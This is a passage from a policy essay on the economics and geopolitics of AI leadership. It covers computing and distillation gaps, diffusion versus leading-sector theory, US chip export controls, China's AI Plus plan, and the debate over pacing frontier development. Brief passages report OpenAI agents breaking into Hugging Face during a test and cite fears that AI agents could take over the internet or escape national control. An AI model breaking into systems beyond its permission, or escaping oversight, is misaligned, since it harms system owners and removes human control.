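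These figures allow a rough check on RAND's ranges. If AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, as Sytsma assumes, a four-month delay means a technology gap of about 1.6-fold, or 0.46 in logarithms. A tenfold gap in deployment would be 2.3. The technology gap stays steady only if it fades as fast as wider use increases it, which requires β to be about a fifth of the fading rate. At the fastest fading rate Sytsma allows, 0.30, β would be only 0.06. The deployment gap is probably smaller than the computing gap, but even a twofold gap would give a β of only 0.2 at that rate. Learning from use therefore seems weak today compared with most of the values in the simulations.

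That could change. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may pull ahead by training models directly on their users' feedback. β measures this feedback loop, which would favour the developer with the most customers. Leading developers could also keep their best models to themselves, leaving rivals less to distil.

Falling costs help followers too. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models running on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. But the strongest open models need far more hardware. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 AI chips, and that the best open model that runs on a single chip scored 23 points below the leader on a general index.

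Leads in income may last longer than leads in technology. In August 2026, eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were open. But closed providers earned 96 per cent of the revenue from models there between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The revenue figure is about a year older, so closed providers' share may have fallen since. If leaders keep most of the income, they can keep buying more hardware even while rivals copy their technology. Reinvesting income in this way is the slower of RAND's two main routes to a lasting lead.

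### Measurements that would settle the question

Sytsma advises governments to watch the strength of these loops instead of waiting for a particular AI milestone. Each important parameter corresponds to something observable.

| What to measure | Sign that leads will erode | Sign that leads will feed on themselves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay on private tests | Steady or shorter as the leader's research speeds up | Longer each year |
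| Improvement from use | Models with few users improve as fast as those with many | Models with more users improve faster |
| AI infrastructure as a share of GDP | Stays near 1 or 2 per cent, or followers match it | Leader heads towards 10 per cent and followers can't match it |
| Use of AI in production | Followers reach the leader's level within a few years | The gap keeps widening |
| Income per person | The leader's growth advantage shrinks | The leader's growth advantage keeps rising |

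The most useful early sign of a lasting lead is how long followers take to match the leader on private tests, but this delay is best compared with the speed of progress. If the best models improve twice as fast and the delay stays at four months, the gap in ability doubles. A longer delay would be stronger evidence of a self-reinforcing lead, especially if the follower's computing power had kept pace. METR estimates that AI made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, so the delay is worth checking soon. If that speedup stays mostly inside the leading companies, the delay should lengthen during 2027.

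Income figures will come too late to give much warning. In RAND's self-reinforcing runs, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times as rich. National accounts would show an unusual growth advantage well before then, but the feedback loops behind it would already have been running for some time.

Rivals can't distill a model that its developer withholds from the public, because they can't train on its answers. Comparing how quickly rivals match withheld and public models could therefore show how much catching up depends on distillation. If they matched both equally quickly, withholding models would do little to preserve a lead.

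## From economic gains to national power and strategy

Extra income gives a state power over others only after its government turns some of it into things it can use against them or withhold from them. To do this, the government has to tax the income, spend the revenue on ships, satellites or foreign loans, and train people to use what it buys. If AI made the US economy 6 per cent larger, it would add about $1.9 trillion a year. If defence kept its present share of GDP, about 3 per cent, the armed forces would get roughly $60 billion more a year. If a rival's economy and defence budget also grew by 6 per cent, its position relative to the United States would not change.

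Some economic gains from AI never reach a government. For example, governments cannot tax the consumer surplus people get from AI tools, because nobody receives it as money. Gains that build up over ten years also do little for a country that faces a crisis in two years.

### Counting resources net of costs

GDP also doesn't deduct what a country must spend to keep itself running. The political scientist Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that analysts should subtract the costs of production, of feeding and caring for the population, and of keeping order and defending the country's own territory. Only the remainder, its net resources, can be used against other states. Long-run records of these costs don't exist, so he approximates net resources by multiplying GDP by GDP per person.

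China had a much larger economy than Britain when the Opium Wars began, but most of its output went to supporting its own people, and it lost. Beckley finds that his measure predicts the winners of wars and disputes since 1816 better than GDP does.

The size of the American lead over China today depends heavily on the measure used. The United States has a GDP of $32 trillion and about 340 million people, while China has a GDP of roughly $20 trillion and 1.4 billion people. The American lead is 1.6 to 1 in GDP but more than 10 to 1 on Beckley's measure. Adjusting China's GDP for its lower prices raises it to about $43 trillion and shrinks the lead on Beckley's measure to a little over 2 to 1.

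In Beckley's formula, a 10 per cent rise in output per person raises a country's score by 21 per cent, because income per person counts twice. That would exaggerate the effect of AI if the gain came with new costs. Suppose AI adds 6 per cent to GDP, but the government spends 2 per cent of GDP supporting people who lost their jobs and firms spend another 2 per cent replacing worn-out chips. Only a third of the gain is then free for other purposes. It is better to subtract such costs directly where the figures exist and use Beckley's shortcut only where they don't.

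### Leading industries or wide diffusion

Political scientists disagree about which economic gains have made countries powerful. According to *leading-sector theory*, a state rises by dominating innovation in a few new industries. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* cites Daniel Drezner's summary of the theory, which describes this dominance as a near-monopoly. Firms that enter first earn high profits, which pay for the next round of inventions, and latecomers struggle to catch up. The usual examples are British cotton mills and steam engines in the first Industrial Revolution, and electricity and chemicals in the second. If the theory holds for AI, power will go to the country with the best developers.

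Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputed this in a 2024 book. He argues that the winner is the country that spreads a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, most widely through its economy. That spread takes decades and depends more on large numbers of ordinary engineers and technicians than on a few brilliant inventors. Wellisz (2024) describes broad adoption as the book's central claim in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund.

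Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* covers three industrial revolutions. Britain had many mechanics who could put iron machinery to use in different trades. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and standardised production more widely and became the largest industrial power. According to a New Yorker article quoted on the publisher's page for the book, little of this depended on being first, as American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the important innovations across steel, electricity, chemicals and cars.

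The most useful case is Japan, because many Americans in the 1980s expected it to overtake them by leading in electronics. Ding and Dafoe (2020) report in *The Logic of Strategic Assets* that foreign suppliers, mainly Japanese, provided 75 per cent of a material used in missile-guidance and radar chips. Yet Japan never overtook the United States, whose firms used computers across more of the economy. However, Japan also had a long economic slump after 1990, so its experience doesn't cleanly separate the two theories.

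The income figures for AI support Ding's argument. Even if the rest of the world spent 1 per cent of its output on American AI, the United States would receive, before costs, only about a quarter of what it could gain from using AI at home. A country that leads the industry but adopts AI slowly would therefore give up most of the gain.

The historical pattern might not repeat. Unlike electricity, AI already speeds up its own development. If that feedback became strong enough, the leader could pull far ahead within a few years, long before a wide base of technicians had time to matter. Ding also studies only three cases, and the countries in them differed in many ways besides technology.

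### Military adoption and chokepoints

Armed forces also face the diffusion problem. Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that a new kind of weapon spreads slowly if it is expensive or if armed forces must reorganise to use it well. Britain built the first aircraft carriers with full-length flight decks, but by 1941 Japan and the United States had learned to fight with them more effectively. Horowitz has since compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a weapon, which implies that reorganisation will matter more than owning the best model.

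Ding and Dafoe give the example of German radar. Germany's navy began work on radar in the early 1930s and at first had better sets than the British, but it told the air force nothing about them. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them but no fighters took off. Britain had weaker equipment but linked it to its fighter squadrons.

The US military had a similar problem with software in the 1980s. Its weapons used 400 programming languages and variants, and when the Pentagon called contractors together to agree on a standard, the Air Force sent nobody. Planning tools that need clean data from every service could fail in the same way.

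A state can also gain power without a larger economy or a better army. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that trade, finance and data tend to flow through a few hubs, and that a government with legal authority over a hub can use it to cut rivals off (the *chokepoint effect*) or to watch what passes through (the *panopticon effect*). In 2012, under Western pressure, the SWIFT payments network disconnected Iranian banks. American officials had earlier used its records to trace terrorist finance.

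Frontier models could serve both as chokepoints and as a means of surveillance. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models was an example of a chokepoint. On surveillance, ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed Chinese military secrets reaching Claude through services that resell access to it. Model developers can also lend governments their expertise directly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations.

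Threatening to cut off access works best when an alternative would take many years to build, as with advanced chipmaking equipment, and worst when a substitute is already available, as with open models for ordinary office work.

### Which abilities are strategic

Ding and Dafoe offer a test for deciding which technologies deserve a government's attention at the highest level:

> strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

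*Importance* is how much the asset adds to economic or military strength. *Externality* is the benefit or risk that firms and individual military services ignore because it falls on others. *Nationalisation* is how far that benefit or risk is confined to one country rather than shared with its rivals. Because the three factors multiply, an asset that scores very low on any one is not strategic. Machine guns, for example, are essential to an army, but almost any country can make or buy them. Basic science has large spillovers, but rivals can read the same papers.

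Ding and Dafoe identify three main reasons why firms and services may neglect something important:

- **Cumulative:** entry is so costly, and experience so valuable, that latecomers rarely catch up. Aircraft engines are an example.
- **Infrastructure:** the benefits spread across the economy or the armed forces, so whoever pays receives only part of them. Railways did this in nineteenth-century America.
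- **Dependency:** few suppliers exist and a rival could cut them off. Britain's blockade did this to Germany's imports of Chilean nitrates, which it needed for explosives, in the First World War.

The table applies the test to the United States in late 2026. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence for each domain, and research has two rows because its results differ so much.

| Domain | Importance | Externality | Nationalisation |
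| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | High | Low to medium: firms keep much of what they save | Low: rivals can use similar models |
| Medical research | High | High: most of the benefit goes to patients | Low: new drugs cross borders |
| Research on AI, chips and weapons | Medium, possibly very high | High: experience accumulates and few firms can enter | High while the results stay secret |
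| Robotics | Low now, high if robots improve | High: parts are concentrated and use yields data | High: factories and suppliers stay where they are |
| Military planning | Unproven | Medium: services neglect shared data and standards | High |

Suppose office work scores 10 for importance and 3 for each of the other two factors, while research on AI and chips scores 5, 8 and 8. Multiplying the scores gives 90 for office work and 320 for the research, so the research is more than three times as strategic despite being half as important. Office work brings the largest economic gain from today's models but ranks below this research, and probably below robotics, as a strategic asset. Military planning ranks last by income and could rank near the top strategically, but only if AI plans win battles, which the trials have not shown.

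The ranking is different for a country that imports its models. Its banks and ministries would depend on a foreign supplier whose service another government can cut off, so office work scores high on externality for that country. Germany or Japan may therefore have a stronger strategic reason than the United States to secure access to office AI, even if a backup model adds nothing to GDP in a normal year.

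For AI as a whole, Ding and Dafoe consider the infrastructure reason the most important and think dependency gets too much attention. They wrote before the current models and before the United States restricted AI chip exports, so dependency probably deserves more weight now than they gave it. They also warn that identifying a strategic asset doesn't justify every policy to support it, because governments often waste money or back the wrong firms.

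### The American drive for dominance

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for the United States to win a race for global dominance in AI. The plan lists more than 90 actions, such as removing regulations, speeding up permits for data centres and exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies. It rests on the premise that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and receive the largest economic and military benefits.

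The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI could cause another "Great Divergence", the historians' name for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026) quotes the council's view that AI could greatly raise the GDP of countries that "embrace it".

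That comparison is better evidence for the value of wide adoption than for one country's dominance. Britain industrialised first, but Belgium, Germany and the United States also pulled away from the rest of the world by industrialising in the same period, using and improving methods that often came from Britain.

According to CADE's *New US report links artificial intelligence to renewed economic divergence*, US advisers found that American private investment in AI exceeds that of China and the European Union combined. They also found that adoption is more dispersed than investment, with middle-income countries accounting for a large share of the world's use.

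The estimated gains don't yet show the great powers diverging. In the OECD's fast case, the top of the American range is 0.2 percentage points a year above China's, which would put the United States 2 per cent further ahead after ten years. At that rate, the ratio of American to Chinese income would take about 350 years to double. The gap with a slow adopter such as Mexico is about 1 point a year, which would double the ratio in 70 years. The advisers' warning therefore applies much more to countries that fail to adopt AI than to China, unless one of the scenarios of self-accelerating growth comes true.

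The plan to export American AI has the same conflict that weakened Davidson's argument. Sales bring in revenue and leverage, but they also help the buyers catch up. A government that mainly wants income and influence should accept this trade-off.

The strategy could fail even if American models still topped the benchmarks. The signs of failure would be that foreign firms gained as much from AI as American ones, data centres earned too little to cover their cost, and allies moved sensitive work to other suppliers because they no longer trusted Washington to keep the service running.

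### Chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, though it has changed the limits several times. It aims to slow China's development of the most capable AI, especially for military use. In Dario Amodei's version of the premise behind these limits, China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in large numbers, and the critical period for building powerful AI probably falls within those years (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

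*If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives figures for estimating how many months of lead a country gains from having more chips. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that this alone should put them 13 months ahead, and that China recovers about half of that lead by training on the answers of American models. The remaining lead of 6.5 months is close to the measured gap of about seven.

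A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to a little over three months. The table extends the calculation, assuming that copying always recovers half of the lead.

| American computing power relative to Chinese | Lead from computing alone | Lead after copying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 times | 16.3 months | 8.1 months |
| 16 times (now) | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
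| 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |

If looser controls let China double its computing power, the American lead would shrink by about 1.6 months. At ordinary growth rates, a delay that short costs a country about 0.1% of its income, so the economic case for controls is weak on these figures. The strategic case is stronger, because an attacker can do a lot of damage in cyber operations in six weeks, and because a small lead could grow if AI speeds up AI research. The calculation also leaves out the effect of chips on how many AI agents a country can run.

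But export controls also reduce the sales that pay for American firms' next generation of technology. Ding and Dafoe noted in 2020 that US firms had about half of the world market for chipmaking equipment, and that European and Japanese competitors could take over any business the American firms gave up in China. Controls also guarantee Chinese chipmakers a home market. China can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American chipmakers depend on.

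The case for the policy depends mostly on whether Amodei is right about a critical period. If the next two or three years decide the outcome, losing sales later matters little. If AI instead spreads over decades, as electricity did, the United States would be giving up part of a long-term advantage for a few months' delay. The recent acceleration in AI research makes the first possibility more credible than it was in 2022, but doesn't prove it.

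The export controls will have failed if China makes enough good chips of its own, the American industry has lost revenue, and American models are no further ahead than before. The ratio of American to Chinese computing power and the gap between the two countries' models are best read together. If the ratio rises but the gap doesn't, China is making up the difference through copying or better software. If the ratio falls, chips are getting past the controls or Chinese production has improved.

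### China's AI Plus plan

China's main published AI strategy, the "AI Plus" plan issued by its State Council, or cabinet, in August 2025, aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. It sets a target for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The plan's premise, which is close to Ding's theory, is that the gains come from using AI throughout the economy, and that models a few months behind the best are good enough for most of those uses.

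The OECD's estimates support that premise, because adoption explains more of the difference between countries than their mix of sectors does. China also has cheap open models and a huge manufacturing industry.

In an interview with The Wire China, Ding argues that the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies. A shortage of chips also limits how many agents Chinese firms can run, even if the models are free, so American export controls could do more economic harm than the estimated delay of a few months suggests.

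Penetration is also a poor target because it can include firms that hardly use AI. Suppose a quarter of the tasks in China's economy are exposed to AI and the gain on each is 30 per cent. If 70 per cent of firms used AI intensively, productivity would rise by about 5 per cent, worth $1 trillion a year in a $20 trillion economy. If only a tenth of those firms used it intensively, as in the European Central Bank's survey, China could still meet its official target, but the gain would be 0.5 per cent, or $100 billion.

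Local officials who have to report high numbers may push firms to install agents that nobody needs. Official statistics could then show success, with penetration above 70 per cent, even if firms that had adopted AI were no more productive than similar firms that hadn't. Beijing also risks frontier progress becoming so fast that a six-month-old model is no longer good enough, at least for defence and cyber operations.

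### What a slowdown would cost

Each of these strategies assumes that frontier development continues at full speed, an assumption that people inside the industry began to question in 2026. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. As Zvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. The obstacle, they wrote, is that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

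In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for slower progress, partly because AI was speeding up its own development and partly because OpenAI's agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that democratic countries coordinate on limits, and that they then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He had opposed a pause in 2023 because the models at the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger.

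Amodei still rejects a complete stop. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants any slowdown to come with limits on China's access to chips and better protection against the theft and copying of models. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called the delay substantial because American companies rarely lead each other by more than a few months, or China by more than 6 to 12 months.

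If Anthropic alone waits six weeks, the American lead over China should hardly change, since OpenAI and Google keep going. If every American developer waited and China didn't slow down, a lead of 6.5 months would fall to five months. But China would probably slow down somewhat, because its developers learn so much from American models. ChinaTalk compares this to cycling, where a rider close behind the leader faces less wind. Chinese developers train on American models' answers, read about methods that others have already tested, and buy training data for less a few months after the leaders did.

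ChinaTalk examines two ways of slowing AI development. In one, governments limit the resources developers may use, such as computing power. Halving American computing power changes the ratio between the two countries as much as doubling China's, so by the earlier calculation it would shorten the American lead by about 1.6 months. Even a cut of three-quarters would leave the United States about three months ahead. These estimates assume that computing power keeps its historical effect on progress. The United States would lose more of its lead if the limits also stopped American developers from using AI to speed up research while China did so freely.

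Developers could instead keep working but hold each model back from the public for longer. If they held models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have nothing newer to copy during that time, so the true gap might stay the same or widen. But American firms and allies would also get each model six months later. By Ding's theory, that delay in adoption could matter more than the gap between laboratories.

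The argument from copying gets weaker as developers protect their models better. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding its models' full reasoning and detecting suspicious use have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If that lasts, the American lead should grow towards 13 months. But Chinese progress would depend less on American progress, so each month of an American slowdown would shrink the lead by more. Copying may also continue, since anyone who uses a model for programming can still see the code it writes and the steps it takes.

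In the earlier example, getting a new model a year sooner was worth about $1.9 trillion to the US economy, so a six-week delay would cost about $220 billion as a one-time loss. This is an upper estimate for an industry-wide delay, because many firms are still reorganising around older models and would lose little by waiting.

Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of badly behaved AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the damage were $500 billion, a six-week delay that cost $220 billion would have to cut the chance of that event by at least 44 percentage points to pay for itself. For a disaster that cost a full year of US output, a cut of 0.7 points would be enough. The economic argument for slowing down therefore depends on the risk of very large disasters, and on whether developers would use the time to prevent them.

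### Racing, restraint and cooperation

Advocates of racing can argue that a lead is easier to lose than to regain. If AI research is becoming self-reinforcing, as it was in most of the RAND simulations that ended with an enormous gap, a delay of a few months now could grow into a permanent gap. They can add that the leader finds software flaws first and can fix its own systems before others attack them, and that a slowdown would make patients wait longer for cures. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) agrees with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

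The weakest step in the argument is the one from a better model to national power. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models becomes military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. He also points out a tension in Amodei's position, because if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh those factors, it is unclear why the country that built it would still control it.

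The case for restraint starts from that possibility. A state gains nothing from winning a race to build a system it can't control, and only its lead lets it slow down safely. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the standard method of training models on human feedback, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until safety and security are much better. Competition also drives more competition. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that Anthropic's effort to lead the field so that it can set a good example also makes its rivals go faster.

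Restraint by one company is hard to verify, however. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. Its products still came out on schedule. Six technology executives signed a voluntary agreement at the White House in September that calls for outside auditors, but it has no legal force, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Longer pauses would also cost much more. By the same estimate, an eighteen-month pause would cost the United States up to $2.9 trillion, and the country would lose its lead if China continued at full speed.

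Cooperation would remove the strategic disadvantage of a delay, because two countries that slow down equally keep their relative positions. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause frontier research together for a couple of years, with strict measures against cheating. Inspectors can look for the many chips and heavy power use that large training runs require. Growth would continue during the pause, because adoption has been slow and firms have yet to make full use of the models they already have.

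The political signs are mixed. According to Alberto, Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and Trump also refused it. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Inspectors would find software improvements much harder to detect than large data centres, and the temptation to cheat would grow as each side came closer to automating research. An agreement that kept American export controls in place would also require China to stop catching up while still short of chips, so Beijing would probably want something in return.

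In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress favour preparing for a slowdown without committing to one yet. They want the government to choose measures that would do little harm if the dangers turned out to be exaggerated. Better ways to inspect data centres and protect models from theft would qualify, since they would be useful whether the government decided to race or to negotiate.
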